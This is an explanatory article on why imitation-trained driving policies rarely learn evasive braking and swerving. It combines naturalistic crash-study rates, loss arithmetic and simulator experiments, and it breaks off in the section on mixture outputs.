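# Why behavior cloning from human driving underrepresents rare evasive maneuvers

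## What behavior cloning copies from a driving log

Behavior cloning trains a driving program to imitate recorded driving. Engineers fit a car with cameras and other sensors, log the sensor data and the driver's actions, and train a neural network to reproduce those actions from the data. The resulting *policy* is a function that maps what the car has observed to a driving action or a planned path. The recorded driver is called the *expert* and is usually a human, but sometimes a program in a simulator. The method goes back at least to ALVINN, a neural network that steered a van in the late 1980s, and *RoaD* (Garcia-Cobo, Igl et al., 2025) still describes it as the typical way to train a driving policy.

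Behavior cloning is appealing because nobody has to write down what good driving consists of. But most driving is uneventful, so a policy that learns from it may follow lanes and keep its distance well, yet be unreliable at the hard braking or swerving that avoids a crash. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper on a driving model from NVIDIA, describes systems of this kind as brittle in rare, safety-critical situations, where there are few examples to learn from.

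### From a log to training pairs

A driving log is a time-stamped stream of camera images, often laser scans as well, along with the car's speed, heading, pedal positions and steering. Training software cuts the stream into pairs. Each pair joins an observation o, normally a short stretch of recent sensor history, to a target y, which is what the expert did next. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey, give the objective in its general form: choose the network's parameters θ to minimize

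(1/N) · Σᵢ L(yᵢ, πθ(oᵢ))

Here N is the number of pairs, πθ(oᵢ) is the policy's output for the i-th observation, and the loss L grows with the gap between that output and the expert's. Behavior cloning minimizes only this average.

Every observation in the sum comes from a situation that the expert's driving led to, so the average weights each state by how often the expert visited it. The formula has no term for collisions or for what would have happened next if the car had followed the policy's output.

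The target y is usually either a control command, such as steering and braking for the next instant, or a path, which is a list of future positions that a separate controller steers the car along.

### Ten seconds of driving, as training data

Suppose a ten-second recording shows a driver going down a city street at 12 meters per second. At 2.6 seconds, a parked car pulls out. At 3.6 seconds, the driver brakes hard, at 6 meters per second squared, and by 5.1 seconds the car has slowed to 3 meters per second. It stays at that speed until the recording ends.

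*Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026) describes a small experiment in the CARLA driving simulator with a policy that outputs controls directly. The experiment records 20 frames per second and gives the policy five frames at a time, or a quarter of a second of camera images, laser scans, motion data and lane positions. The policy returns throttle and brake values between 0 and 1 and a steering value between −1 and 1. With this setup, the ten seconds yield 200 frames and 196 overlapping windows, and the target includes hard braking in 30 of those windows.

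In one window, the driver might have the brake at 0.8, no throttle and the wheel straight, while the policy outputs brake 0.1, throttle 0.2 and steering 0.01. For errors of this size, Kieto's loss is half the squared throttle error, plus half the squared brake error, plus the squared steering error. That gives 0.02 + 0.245 + 0.0001, or about 0.265. If the policy instead brakes at 0.8 on an empty road where the driver braked at 0.1, and the other two errors stay the same, the loss is again 0.265, even though the first mistake might kill someone and the second would annoy a passenger or the driver behind. Other versions of the recipe differ only in detail. *Investigating Behavior Cloning from Few Demonstrations for Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, uses two outputs, acceleration and steering, and describes the loss as a mean squared error.

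Path prediction divides the same recording differently. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* uses about two seconds of history to predict the next 6.4 seconds as 64 waypoints, one every tenth of a second. In a ten-second recording, the decision moment must therefore fall between 2.0 and 3.6 seconds, which gives 17 training pairs if the software samples every tenth of a second. Other systems predict coarser paths. *SimWAM* (2026), for example, predicts 8 waypoints over four seconds on one benchmark and 20 over five seconds on another.

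In the last of these, at the instant the driver starts to brake, the recorded path ends about 26 meters ahead. A policy that kept its speed would end up 77 meters ahead, well past the parked car. Its waypoints would lie on average 23 meters from the recorded ones, a measure that researchers often report and call the displacement error. NVIDIA's team converts the path into 64 accelerations and 64 curvatures, because training directly on positions often converged worse due to sensor noise. It sorts each value into one of a fixed set of bins and trains the network to give high probability to the recorded bin. A separate decoder, which learns from the same recorded controls, produces the path when the car drives. Of the 128 accelerations and curvatures, 15 describe the emergency and the rest describe a car going straight at a constant speed.

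In six of the 17 pairs, all among the earliest, the history ends before the parked car has moved, but the target path already includes the braking. The observation in those pairs therefore does not contain the reason for the maneuver. NVIDIA's team had a related problem when annotators wrote explanations for recorded decisions. Annotators who could watch a whole clip were liable to cite events that happened after the decision. The team's labeling tool now separates the two seconds of history from the six seconds that follow. This fixes the written explanations, but the target path still includes whatever the driver did next.

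### Open loop and closed loop

An *open-loop test* checks whether training worked by comparing the policy's predictions with recorded driving, without letting the policy drive. A *closed-loop test* puts the policy in control, in a simulator or on a road, so that each action changes what it observes next. Behavior cloning is open-loop training, and NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* describes most training recipes in the field as open-loop too, but any car on the road operates in closed loop.

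Kieto's experiment includes both open-loop and closed-loop evidence. In open loop, the steering error averaged about 0.013 on parts of the recordings held back from training. That is a close fit, though those parts came from the same drives as the training data. In closed loop, the policy drove for hours in the simulator without a collision or human help. At 20 decisions per second, a one-minute drive has a horizon, written T, of 1,200 decisions, so this is a real achievement for a small network trained on about three hours of driving. But Kieto reports that he watched this result and did not measure it, and the road had no traffic or pedestrians, so the policy never had anything to avoid.

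Simulators add a case in between, called *log playback*, in which the policy drives but the other road users repeat their recorded motion whatever it does. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares this to stepping into a video replay, and gives the example of a vehicle cutting across three lanes of a freeway. If the tested car swerves or brakes, the replayed traffic carries on as before, whereas traffic in a full closed-loop simulation would react. (Waymo calls such replay "open-loop simulation", but this differs from the sense of "open-loop" above because the tested car does move.) The difference is large in emergencies. A policy that brakes a second earlier than the recorded driver may be hit from behind by a replayed car whose real driver would have slowed down.

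### Where cloning stands in 2026

Few developers of recent systems stop at cloning. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, call imitation a "policy bootstrapper" because it gives a strong starting point for normal driving but cannot by itself ensure safety over long drives once conditions differ from the training data. Yang and colleagues divide their survey the same way, into imitation and then "post-training", meaning any later refinement. Developers' own papers mostly follow this sequence. *Alpamayo-R1* learns paths and written explanations by imitation, then trains on rewards. *DriveFoundry* (2026), from the carmaker Xiaomi EV, also ends with a reward-based stage. On one benchmark, *SimWAM* applies its reward stage only to scenes where the imitation-trained policy had scored below 90. In *CLEAR* (2026), the cloned policy still supplies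 a base path and reward-based training learns limited corrections to it, so the second stage can fix the first stage's errors only within the range of those corrections.

According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company once relied heavily on manual driving data, but its autonomous mileage now far exceeds its manual mileage, and it also trains its driver on rewards in simulation. *DriveZero* (2026) gets its driving behavior from a teacher program that learns by trial and error in simulation, with access to information that a camera-only car would not have. *DriveZero* presents this as a practical choice because a camera-only policy is poorly suited to that much trial and error. In designs of this type, the camera policy then learns by copying the teacher program instead of a human driver.

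The imitation stage can use a very large amount of data. The model card for NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) lists roughly 115,000 hours of driving video with recorded trajectories, equivalent to about 41 million ten-second segments. At least some of these very likely contain emergencies.

### Two shortages and four ways to lose a maneuver

Rare events in driving data include evasive maneuvers and recoveries, which are rare for different reasons. An *evasive maneuver* is hard braking or swerving to avoid a collision that would otherwise happen, like the driver's response to the parked car. Its cause lies outside the car, and logs contain few examples because emergencies are rare. A *recovery* is the return to normal driving after the car has gone off course, for example by drifting over the lane line or taking a bend too wide. Logs contain few recoveries because competent drivers seldom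 make these mistakes. They correct the steering while the car is still well inside its lane.

A fleet that drives twice as far should record about twice as many emergencies, but it will still record very few recoveries from the peculiar errors a learned policy makes, because its drivers don't make those errors. Hiring better drivers makes recoveries even scarcer, and so does data cleaning. NVIDIA's annotators discard clips that show illegal or unsafe driving before explaining the rest. This is sensible if the policy will copy the remaining clips, but it removes drivers' mistakes along with whatever the drivers did to recover from them.

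Kieto's data has both shortages. The brake is on in 2.0% of the windows, and none of that braking was for another road user because the simulated roads were empty. The data does include small recoveries, since each recording starts with the car up to 25 centimeters and 3 degrees out of line, which the expert (here mainly the simulator's autopilot) has to correct. Kieto saw the trained policy recover from much larger deviations, even from off the road. He did not count how often it succeeded, but the observation suggests that a policy can sometimes do things that are missing from its log.

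A single event can also require both evasion and recovery. A policy that swerves around the parked car a little late ends up at an angle to its lane and close to oncoming traffic, and must then recover.

Even after training on a very large log, then, a policy may fail to brake for a car that pulls out. The maneuver can get lost at any of four points:

- **The log does not contain it.** Perhaps no driver in the fleet met the situation, or a filter removed it. Kieto keeps a window only if at least three of its five frames share a steering direction. The windows this discards are those with left, straight and right steering inside a quarter of a second, which is roughly what a violent swerve looks like.
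- **The log contains it, but ordinary driving outweighs it.** The objective is an average, and 30 windows of hard braking may sit among many millions of windows of cruising.
- **Training ties it to the wrong cue.** In the ten-second recording, 29 of the 30 braking windows come directly after a moment when the driver was already braking. A policy that brakes whenever the car is already slowing would match nearly all of them without any use of the parked car.
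- **The car needs it in a state the log never covers.** The policy may have drifted toward the parked cars, or be going faster than any recorded driver did on that street, when one of them pulls out.

Several of these problems can occur at once, and they show up differently. Counting the emergencies in the log shows whether a maneuver is missing. If the maneuver is present but outweighed, the policy should predict those seconds poorly, though this may only be visible when they are evaluated separately. A policy that relies on the wrong cue may predict the same seconds well. Comparing the policy with the log cannot detect a failure in a state that the log does not include.

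## How rarely human drivers record an emergency, and what more data adds

Traffic-safety researchers have been counting emergencies in ordinary driving for more than twenty years, mainly to find out why people crash. In these *naturalistic driving studies*, they put cameras and sensors in volunteers' cars, record the volunteers driving as usual, and search the recordings for emergencies. The results are a reasonable guide to how many evasive maneuvers a log of human driving will contain.

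### Crashes and near-crashes per mile

*The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study* (Dingus, Klauer and colleagues, 2006) followed 241 drivers in and around Washington, DC, for about a year, most of them in their own cars. According to Virginia Tech (2006), whose transportation institute ran the study, the cars covered nearly 2 million miles in 42,300 hours and had 82 crashes, 761 near-crashes and 8,295 milder incidents. Crashes occurred roughly every 24,000 miles, and near-crashes every 2,600 miles, or 56 hours of driving. The crash count includes slight contacts, and only 15 of the 82 crashes led to a police report.

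A near-crash here means somebody had to brake, steer or accelerate close to the limits of their vehicle to avoid a crash. *Analyses of Rear-End Crashes and Near-Crashes* (Lee, Llaneras and colleagues, 2007), a follow-up on the same data, gives braking above 0.5 g or sideways acceleration above 0.4 g as a guide. One g is 9.8 meters per second squared, so the driver who braked for the parked car in the earlier example reached about 0.6 g. A near-crash is therefore roughly a successful evasive maneuver, though sometimes the other party made it. In 70 of the study's 450 rear-end near-crashes, for example, the danger came from the car behind.

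SHRP 2, the second Strategic Highway Research Program, recorded about 3,400 drivers at six US sites between 2010 and 2013. According to the Transportation Research Board's *What is the SHRP 2 Safety Data?*, the data cover about 35 million miles and include more than a million hours of video, 1,541 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes. The crash rate per mile is almost the same as in the 100-Car Study, but the near-crash rate is a fifth as high.

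The two projects probably found different fractions of the near-crashes that took place, since it is hard to believe that the SHRP 2 drivers had a fifth as many near-crashes and still crashed as often. Hankey, Perez and McClafferty (2016), in *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database*, ran a dozen detection algorithms over 5.5 million trip files, and staff then checked the flagged moments on video, so the count leaves out any near-crash the algorithms missed. The figure of 2,705 is also an early one. Seacrist, Douglas and colleagues (2020), in *Near crash characteristics among risky drivers using the SHRP2 naturalistic driving study*, used a 2017 update with over 3,000 additional events. Their four age groups alone had 4,818 near-crashes in 22.3 million miles, though drivers under 25 account for more than half of those miles.

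| Data | Crashes per million miles | Near-crashes per million miles | Miles per near-crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-Car Study | 41 | 380 | 2,600 |
| SHRP 2, early count | 44 | 77 | 12,900 |
| SHRP 2, after the 2017 update, four age groups | 59 | 216 | 4,600 |

So the rate of near-crashes is uncertain by a factor of about five. This matters little to the argument about behavior cloning, because evasive maneuvers are extremely scarce at either end of the range.

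### From events to frames

The cloning objective averages over frames, so the relevant quantity is the share of frames in which somebody is performing an evasive maneuver. If a log of H hours contains n maneuvers of d seconds each, and the software samples f frames per second, then

share = (n · d · f) / (3,600 · H · f)

If d is two seconds, slightly longer than the 1.5 seconds of hard braking in the earlier example, and f is ten frames per second, the 761 near-crashes of the 100-Car Study occupy 761 × 2 × 10 = 15,220 frames. The whole log has 42,300 × 3,600 × 10 frames, or about 1.52 billion, so evasive maneuvers make up about one frame in 100,000. The same calculation for the early SHRP 2 count gives 54,100 frames out of 36 billion, or about one in 670,000.

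A faster camera wouldn't change the share of frames that show evasive maneuvers, because the sampling rate cancels out. Assuming longer maneuvers would raise it, but even at ten seconds each, the share in the 100-Car Study would be only one frame in 20,000. Adding the crashes would raise the share by about a tenth in the 100-Car Study and by more than half in SHRP 2 if every driver who crashed had tried to avoid it, but many did not.

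Lee and colleagues searched part of the 100-Car data for hard braking of any cause and found that drivers braked harder than 0.7 g about once in 100 hours. If each event lasts two seconds, that is about one frame in 180,000, which falls between the two estimates.

At these rates, NVIDIA's 115,000 hours of driving video would contain roughly 300 to 2,100 near-crashes if the drivers resembled those in the two studies. ChauffeurNet, a Waymo model from 2018, was trained on about 60 days of driving, which would include roughly 4 to 26 near-crashes at the same rates.

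### What drivers do, and how late

Lee and colleagues also classified how drivers responded to conflicts with a vehicle ahead. The percentages below are shares of the events in each column.

| Driver's response | Crashes (15) | Near-crashes (380) | Milder incidents (5,783) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braked only | 40.0 | 69.7 | 85.3 |
| Braked and steered | 6.7 | 27.4 | 9.3 |
| Steered only | 0 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
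| Accelerated and steered | 0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| No reaction | 46.7 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Other | 6.7 | 0 | 0.2 |

Drivers respond to emergencies mostly by braking. The pattern is similar in SHRP 2, even though it includes other types of conflict. Seacrist and colleagues found that drivers in that dataset braked in 73% of near-crashes and combined braking with steering in another 23%.

Swerves are therefore much scarcer than the overall near-crash rate suggests. In nearly 2 million miles of driving, only 115 near-crashes with a vehicle ahead involved any steering, and steering was the driver's only response in just seven of them. Drivers went left about as often as right, so a policy would have fewer than 60 examples of each to learn from. Each swerve also depended on which neighboring lane was free.

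After the brake lights of the car ahead came on, drivers took 1.3 seconds on average to brake in near-crashes and 1.0 seconds in the milder incidents. A car moving at 12 meters per second covers about 16 meters in 1.3 seconds. In the milder incidents, drivers looking away from the road when the lights came on took about 0.6 seconds longer to brake than those looking ahead.

Almost half of the drivers who hit the vehicle in front did nothing to avoid it. There were only 15 such crashes, so the percentage is imprecise, but the reason is fairly clear from the video. About 64% of the drivers who crashed had taken their eyes off the road for more than two seconds, compared with about 15% in near-crashes. Seacrist and colleagues found that the odds of an evasive maneuver were 61 times higher in near-crashes than in crashes. Some of that gap follows from the definition, since an event counts as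 a near-crash only if somebody takes evasive action.

### Why the recorded examples are uneven teachers

Suppose a driver brakes 1.3 seconds after the car ahead does, and the braking lasts two seconds. At 20 frames per second, the log has 26 frames in which the lead car's brake lights are on but the driver has not yet braked, followed by 40 frames of braking. Behavior cloning treats all 66 as correct. Many of the first 26 are harmless, because brake lights ahead often call for no response. But a policy that fits all 66 perfectly will copy the driver's delay as well as the maneuver, even though a computer could have braked sooner.

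The delay also depends on where the driver was looking, which most driving policies cannot observe. Two recordings may show nearly the same scene, but with the brake on in only one of them because the other driver was reading a message. The crash recordings are even worse to learn from, because in 7 of the 15 crashes into a vehicle ahead, the training target for every frame up to the impact is to do nothing.

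Even a successful maneuver may be a poor example to imitate. Median peak braking was 0.74 g in the near-crashes, compared with 0.19 g in ordinary driving, yet across all the rear-end conflicts only about 15% of the cars in front had braked harder than 0.55 g. Lee and colleagues suspect that many drivers noticed the danger late and braked harder to compensate. Their direct evidence is thin, because reaction time had almost no correlation with peak braking (−0.08) and only a weak one with average braking (0.24). If they are right, a good driver would have braked earlier and more gently in many of these situations, but the log doesn't contain that response.

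The recorded driver also caused many of the emergencies. Seacrist and colleagues excluded near-crashes in which someone else was at fault, along with some minor ones, which left 2,916 of their 4,818. So in at least three out of five near-crashes, the recorded driver made an obvious mistake and then recovered, and a policy that copies the whole recording learns both the mistake and the recovery.

Better drivers have fewer emergencies to record. Drivers aged 35 to 54 had 103 at-fault near-crashes per million miles, compared with 185 for teenagers. The gap in crash rates was proportionally larger, at 3.9 per million miles against 23.5. An analysis of the 100-Car Study published by NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, found that 7% of the drivers had no crashes, near-crashes or incidents, while the worst 7% each had at least three crashes or minor collisions within a year. A sensible developer would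 exclude the worst group from the data, but that would also remove a disproportionate number of emergencies.

However, a low near-crash rate does not always indicate skill. Drivers aged 70 and over had the fewest at-fault near-crashes of any group, 73 per million miles, but crashed about as often as teenagers. Presumably, they crashed in some situations where other drivers would have had only a near-crash.

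Filtering makes recorded emergencies even rarer. NVIDIA's annotators, as described earlier, discard clips of unsafe driving, which would include many at-fault near-crashes. Filtering can also remove unusual moments from simulated data. For *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) collected more than 400 hours of driving in the CARLA simulator, then used simple rules to remove simulation failures, duplicates and "edge cases", and kept 100 hours. Some of what they removed was surely junk, but a rule that removes odd-looking data can't distinguish emergencies from other oddities.

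### What a larger fleet adds

Collecting data from more cars partly solves this problem, because a large enough fleet will record plenty of emergencies. If a million customer-owned cars each covered 12,000 miles a year, their drivers would have between 900,000 and 4.6 million near-crashes annually at the rates above.

The share of emergencies would not change, though, because cruising would grow as fast as near-crashes. Evasive maneuvers would still make up at most one frame in 100,000. To raise the share, the company has to find the emergencies and leave out most of the other driving.

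Emergencies are hard to find in recorded driving. Dingus and colleagues concluded that numerical criteria alone could not identify near-crashes, because the cars often moved just as they do in ordinary driving, so a person had to check the video. Lee and colleagues found that about 3% of 189,067 ordinary braking events exceeded 0.4 g, as did 75% of 65 rear-end crashes and near-crashes. A search at that threshold would return about 5,700 ordinary stops and 49 emergencies. A threshold of 0.7 g would exclude nearly all the ordinary stops, but it would also miss many of the near-crashes, whose median peak was only 0.74 g. Software that interprets video can now do better than a braking threshold, but ordinary stops still far outnumber emergencies in the data it has to search.

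If the extra miles come from driverless taxis, the logged actions are those of the company's own software. These logs are useful for finding difficult situations, but they contain no human responses to them.

Collecting enough examples of each type of emergency is harder. Among drivers aged 35 to 54, Seacrist and colleagues found 72.5 at-fault rear-end near-crashes per million miles, 5.1 with pedestrians or cyclists, and 0.5 head-on. To record 100 examples of each from such drivers, a fleet would need about 1.4 million miles for rear-end near-crashes, 20 million for those with pedestrians or cyclists, and 200 million for head-on ones. The head-on estimate is very rough because it is based on about three events. Examples in specific conditions would take even more driving. If one in ten head-on near-crashes happened in rain, and a quarter of those happened at night, recording 100 on rainy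 nights would take 8 billion miles.

If a kind of emergency occurs at random λ times per mile, the probability that a log of M miles contains no example of it is e^(−λM). For an emergency that happens once in 100 million miles, a log the size of SHRP 2 has a 70% chance of containing none. There may be a great many kinds of emergency this rare, in which case a larger log will keep adding new kinds, mostly with a single example each, along with many more examples of the common ones.

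Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that this combination of rare events and an environment with very many variables is the root of the safety problem in automated driving. They show that if only a fraction ρ of the samples carries useful information, a training step computed from all the samples has at least 1/ρ times the variance of one computed from the useful samples alone. If ρ is one in a million, an equally steady step would require a million times as much data.

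That figure is probably too pessimistic for most of training. It assumes that ordinary samples are as noisy as critical ones, which Liu and Feng expect mainly at the start, when the network's weights are random. But it also assumes that the network learns nothing from ordinary samples on average, which can only be true later, once it drives well in normal conditions. By then, ordinary samples should be less noisy.

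However, the variety of emergencies is a problem only to the extent that a policy fails to generalize. A policy that has learned to brake for a van that pulls out in sunshine may well brake for a truck that pulls out in the rain, without 100 examples of each combination of vehicle and weather. How far policies generalize has to be measured, and a few experiments have looked at what happens when a policy is trained on more driving.

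### The NoCrash experiment

Codevilla and colleagues trained cloned policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of their simulated driving and tested them in closed loop on their NoCrash benchmark. The expert they cloned was a program that knew the positions of all cars and pedestrians. Each test had 25 trips through a town with no traffic, regular traffic or dense traffic, and a trip succeeded if the car reached its goal in time without a significant collision. Training used one town and four kinds of weather, and the tests added a second town and two new kinds of weather.

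Training on 10 hours of driving gave the best results on most tests. The table shows the percentage of successful trips after training on 10 and 100 hours, averaged over three benchmark runs.

| Test conditions | No traffic: 10 h / 100 h | Regular traffic: 10 h / 100 h | Dense traffic: 10 h / 100 h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same town and weather as in training | 97 / 96 | 83 / 87 | 43 / 42 |
| New weather | 99 / 99 | 77 / 80 | 47 / 38 |
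| New town | 66 / 72 | 50 / 49 | 23 / 21 |
| New town and new weather | 91 / 55 | 57 / 43 | 25 / 13 |

Ten times as much data made little difference under familiar conditions and made performance much worse when both the town and the weather were new. Codevilla and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity, since the additional hours mostly repeated behavior that was already common in the data. Their explanation is plausible because the training town had only 2.9 kilometers of road, so the expert must have driven the same streets hundreds of times in 100 hours.

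The table's success rates are weaker evidence about evasive maneuvers than they appear, because they don't show that collisions sometimes fell and sometimes rose with more data. With no traffic, in a new town and new weather, nearly the whole drop in success from 91% to 55% came from trips that ran out of time, which rose from 4% to 42%. Many of those cars had stopped and not started again, a failure known as the inertia problem. In regular traffic under the same conditions, the share of trips ending in a collision fell from 37% to 29%, though a stationary car also has fewer chances to hit anything. In dense traffic in new weather, collisions with pedestrians and vehicles rose from 38% of trips to 49%.

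In NoCrash, pedestrians could step into the road without warning, and the expert was programmed to stop for them. But the expert never changed lanes or overtook, so a policy could not have learned from its driving to swerve around an obstacle, however much data was collected. The benchmark measured completed trips but did not count how often the policy met an emergency or responded correctly.

The decline with more data also depended on pre-training. The main results used a network first trained to recognize objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Without that step, the policies trained on 100 hours did best overall, but they still did worse than the pre-trained network did with less data. Codevilla and colleagues also found that retraining the same model with different random seeds could change its success rate in traffic by as much as 42%. The decline is therefore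 good evidence that more of the same driving can stop helping, but weak evidence that more driving generally makes a policy worse.

In the experiment, the policy reacted better to vehicles whose model and color were common in the training data than to unusual ones. Codevilla and colleagues noted this informally and gave no figures, but it suggests that what the policy had learned about braking for cars did not fully generalize to unusual ones.

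### Ten percent of Waymo's log

A Waymo experiment avoids some of these limits because it used real driving from many places. *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) started with more than 14,000 hours of driving, cut into over 5 million ten-second segments. The driving came from humans and well-tested versions of Waymo's own software. In a random sample, about half of the segments had no other road users moving, and in another quarter the other road users were not necessarily close enough to matter.

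They then trained one driving agent on the full log and another on a random tenth of it. In closed-loop simulation, the first collided in 1.46% of test segments and the second in 1.50%, a difference well within the margin of error.

Choosing the tenth carefully did help. Waymo had run earlier versions of its planning software through many recorded scenes in simulation, and knew which scenes had led to collisions or near misses. Bronstein and colleagues trained a separate model to predict these outcomes from the recording alone, and used its predictions to score the difficulty of every segment. An agent trained only on the hardest tenth collided in 1.23% of test segments, compared with 4.15% for one trained only on the easiest tenth.

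The agent trained on the hardest tenth did no better than the random-tenth agent on easy segments, and often did worse at following its route and staying on the road. The best overall result came from a schedule that began with an even mix and gradually moved toward difficult segments, which reduced collisions to 1.25% without much loss elsewhere.

This comes closer to measuring emergencies than NoCrash does, because the team also reported separate results for the hardest 1% of segments. On those, the agents trained mainly on hard segments collided far less often than the one trained on a random tenth. But the team measured collisions, which an agent can avoid by slowing down early as well as by braking hard or swerving. The hardest tenth also contains half a million segments. At the naturalistic rates, 14,000 hours of human driving would include only about 40 to 250 near-crashes, so nearly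 all of those segments must have been busy scenes rather than emergencies.

Two details of the setup limit the conclusion about data size. The agent combined behavior cloning with adversarial imitation, in which the policy drives in simulation and a second network is trained to distinguish its driving from the expert's. Every agent also trained for the same 200,000 steps, so the one with the full log had more varied data but no more training. A larger network trained for longer might well benefit from the other 90%.

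A large fleet's driving log is valuable mainly because the company can search it for difficult segments. A company with ten times as many miles has ten times as many candidates to pick from, but it loses most of that advantage if it trains on all the data in its recorded proportions.

### Coverage in the 2026 CARLA experiment

Kieto, whose small CARLA policy appeared earlier, focused more on what his recordings covered than on how long they were. He began with about seven minutes of manual driving. By his account, this was enough for a policy to follow the road, though roughly one drive in ten ended in a collision. He recorded several more hours, then wrote a program that went through every starting point on the map, found the possible turns at the next junction, and recorded the simulator's autopilot until it had the required number of examples of each turn. The final policy, trained on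 3.3 hours from this last stage, drove for hours without a collision.

The amount of data and other parts of the system also changed, so the improvement can't be credited to coverage alone. Kieto lists a controlled comparison, with training sets from 7 minutes to 3.3 hours, as future work. The simulation had no other road users, so it did not test evasive maneuvers.

The experiment does show how easily a balanced set of recordings becomes unbalanced when software cuts it into frames. Kieto had balanced his recordings by type of turn, but 89% of the training windows showed straight driving, because a car spends most of a 30-second recording approaching or leaving the junction. The policy's errors on right turns were about twice as large as on straight roads.

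Evasive maneuvers would be rare even in a training set made entirely of near-crash recordings. The 100-Car Study saved 90 seconds of video around each suspicious moment, and an evasive maneuver might take up two of those seconds. With recordings of that length, about 98% of the training set would still be other driving.

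## How the training loss treats a rare maneuver

The 100-Car Study suggests that roughly one frame in 100,000 shows an emergency. If a log does contain such frames, how much a cloned policy learns from them depends on how heavily they count in the training loss and on which prediction gives the lowest loss when scenes that look alike turn out differently.

### Frequency times error

Divide the training frames into groups. If group i makes up a share pᵢ of the frames, and the policy's average loss on that group is ℓᵢ, the loss over the whole log is

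L = Σᵢ pᵢ · ℓᵢ

Each group of frames contributes its frequency times its average loss to the total training loss. Suppose one frame in 100,000 is evasive, and the policy ignores emergencies, so its average loss is 100 on evasive frames and 1 on ordinary ones. The total is 0.99999 × 1 + 0.00001 × 100 = 1.00099. If the policy handled emergencies as well as ordinary driving, the total would be 1. Failing in every emergency therefore raises the loss by only about 0.1%, which slightly smoother lane keeping could offset.

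Training lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, the software uses a batch of frames to compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the network's weights. *CARE-Drive* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a driving model from the carmaker Chery, uses batches of 128 scenes. If one frame in 100,000 were evasive, only about one such batch in 780 would contain an evasive frame.

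The imbalance shrinks during training because the loss on ordinary frames falls. If it fell from 1 to 0.01 while the loss on evasive frames stayed at 100, evasive frames would account for 9% of the total loss. But human inconsistency limits how far the ordinary loss can fall. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) points out that different drivers, and even the same driver on different occasions, make different choices in the same situation. No policy can predict all of those choices, so the remaining error on millions of ordinary frames still outweighs the error on emergencies.

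### Two kinds of averaging

Under squared error, the best single prediction for a given observation is the mean of the actions that followed it in the log. If a is the prediction, y the recorded action and ȳ the mean, the expected loss is (a − ȳ)² plus the variance of y, and only the first term depends on the prediction.

Suppose a car stops directly ahead, with room on both sides, and half the recorded drivers swerve 2 meters to the left while half swerve 2 meters to the right. The mean is zero, so the prediction that minimizes squared error is to drive straight into the car. The expected squared error is 4 for driving straight and 8 for swerving 2 meters to either side, because the swerve is right half the time and 4 meters off the other half. *Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system* (Glassner, Gispan and colleagues, 2019) describes the same failure in a policy that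 learns to overtake an obstacle.

Suppose 100 scenes look the same to the policy, and the driver braked at 8 m/s² in one of them and did not brake in the other 99. The prediction that minimizes expected squared error is the average, 0.01 × 8 = 0.08 m/s². Braking at that rate for three seconds would slow the car by about a quarter of a meter per second, which a passenger would hardly notice. The expected loss is 0.634 for this prediction, 0.64 for never braking and 63.4 for always braking at 8 m/s².

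No driver took the average of the two swerves, although the average braking is almost exactly what most drivers did. Switching to absolute error, which Ma and colleagues use for their base path, doesn't help in either case. The median minimizes absolute error, so the best braking prediction becomes exactly zero. For the swerve, every position between 2 meters left and 2 meters right gives the same loss, including the one where the car hits the obstacle.

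### Frequencies and stakes

If a crash is possible in one of 100 scenes that look alike, a sensible driver slows down in all of them. Suppose a needless hard stop causes 1 unit of harm and a missed emergency causes C. If the only options are to brake hard or keep going, braking is better when 0.01 × C is greater than 0.99, or C is above 99. A collision with a pedestrian is surely more than 99 times as bad as an unnecessary stop.

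The behavior cloning loss has no term for how severe a crash would be. It depends on how often drivers braked and how far the prediction is from what they did, so it is the same whether failing to brake would have led to a scratched bumper or a death. Human drivers do consider severity, and where they slow down in advance, the policy can copy that, but only to the extent that they actually did it.

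A reward can reflect how serious an accident is, but rare accidents make it hard to optimize. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a reward of −r for an accident with probability p, and a reward between −1 and 1 for every other drive. The accident changes the expected reward by −pr. To keep p at or below one in a billion, r has to be much larger than a billion, or reckless overtaking may still raise the average reward. But the variance of the reward is about pr². With r at ten billion, the variance is about 100 billion, and the program would need a billion drives on average to encounter one accident. They therefore use a planner with fixed rules for safety and learning for the other decisions.

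### When rarity would not matter

These calculations do not show that a rare maneuver must be lost. The training loss can also be written as a sum over observations:

L = Σₒ p(o) · E[loss | o]

If the network can choose its output for each observation separately, it can minimize each term separately. The factor p(o) scales each term but does not change which output minimizes it. So with unlimited data, enough capacity and scenes that the policy can tell apart, rarity alone would not make the learned action wrong. The policy would brake at 8 m/s² in the one scene that required it, even if that scene made up a billionth of the log.

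The assumption of unlimited data fails because even a very large driving log will contain many kinds of emergency only once or not at all.

Scenes that require an evasive maneuver also can't always be distinguished from ordinary ones. A pedestrian behind a van, for example, is invisible until the last moment. In the parked-car example, six training pairs have histories that end before the car moves. Nothing in those observations indicates a need for hard braking, so an average over similar streets is the right answer. With enough examples, a policy could learn to respond in the other 11 pairs.

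The effect of model capacity is harder to judge. Ma and colleagues added about 157 million parameters to the part of their model that outputs the path. Its score on NAVSIM, a benchmark that rates paths from 0 to 100 for safety, progress and comfort, rose only from 86.46 to 86.51. This suggests that the size of that part was not the main limit, although a general driving score is weak evidence about emergencies. On present evidence, the shortage of data is probably the most serious of the three problems.

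### Outputs that allow several answers

A network can avoid averaging left and right swerves if it outputs a distribution over actions instead of a single action.

A *mixture* output gives several candidate paths, each with a probability and a spread. Glassner and colleagues use two candidates and train the network to minimize

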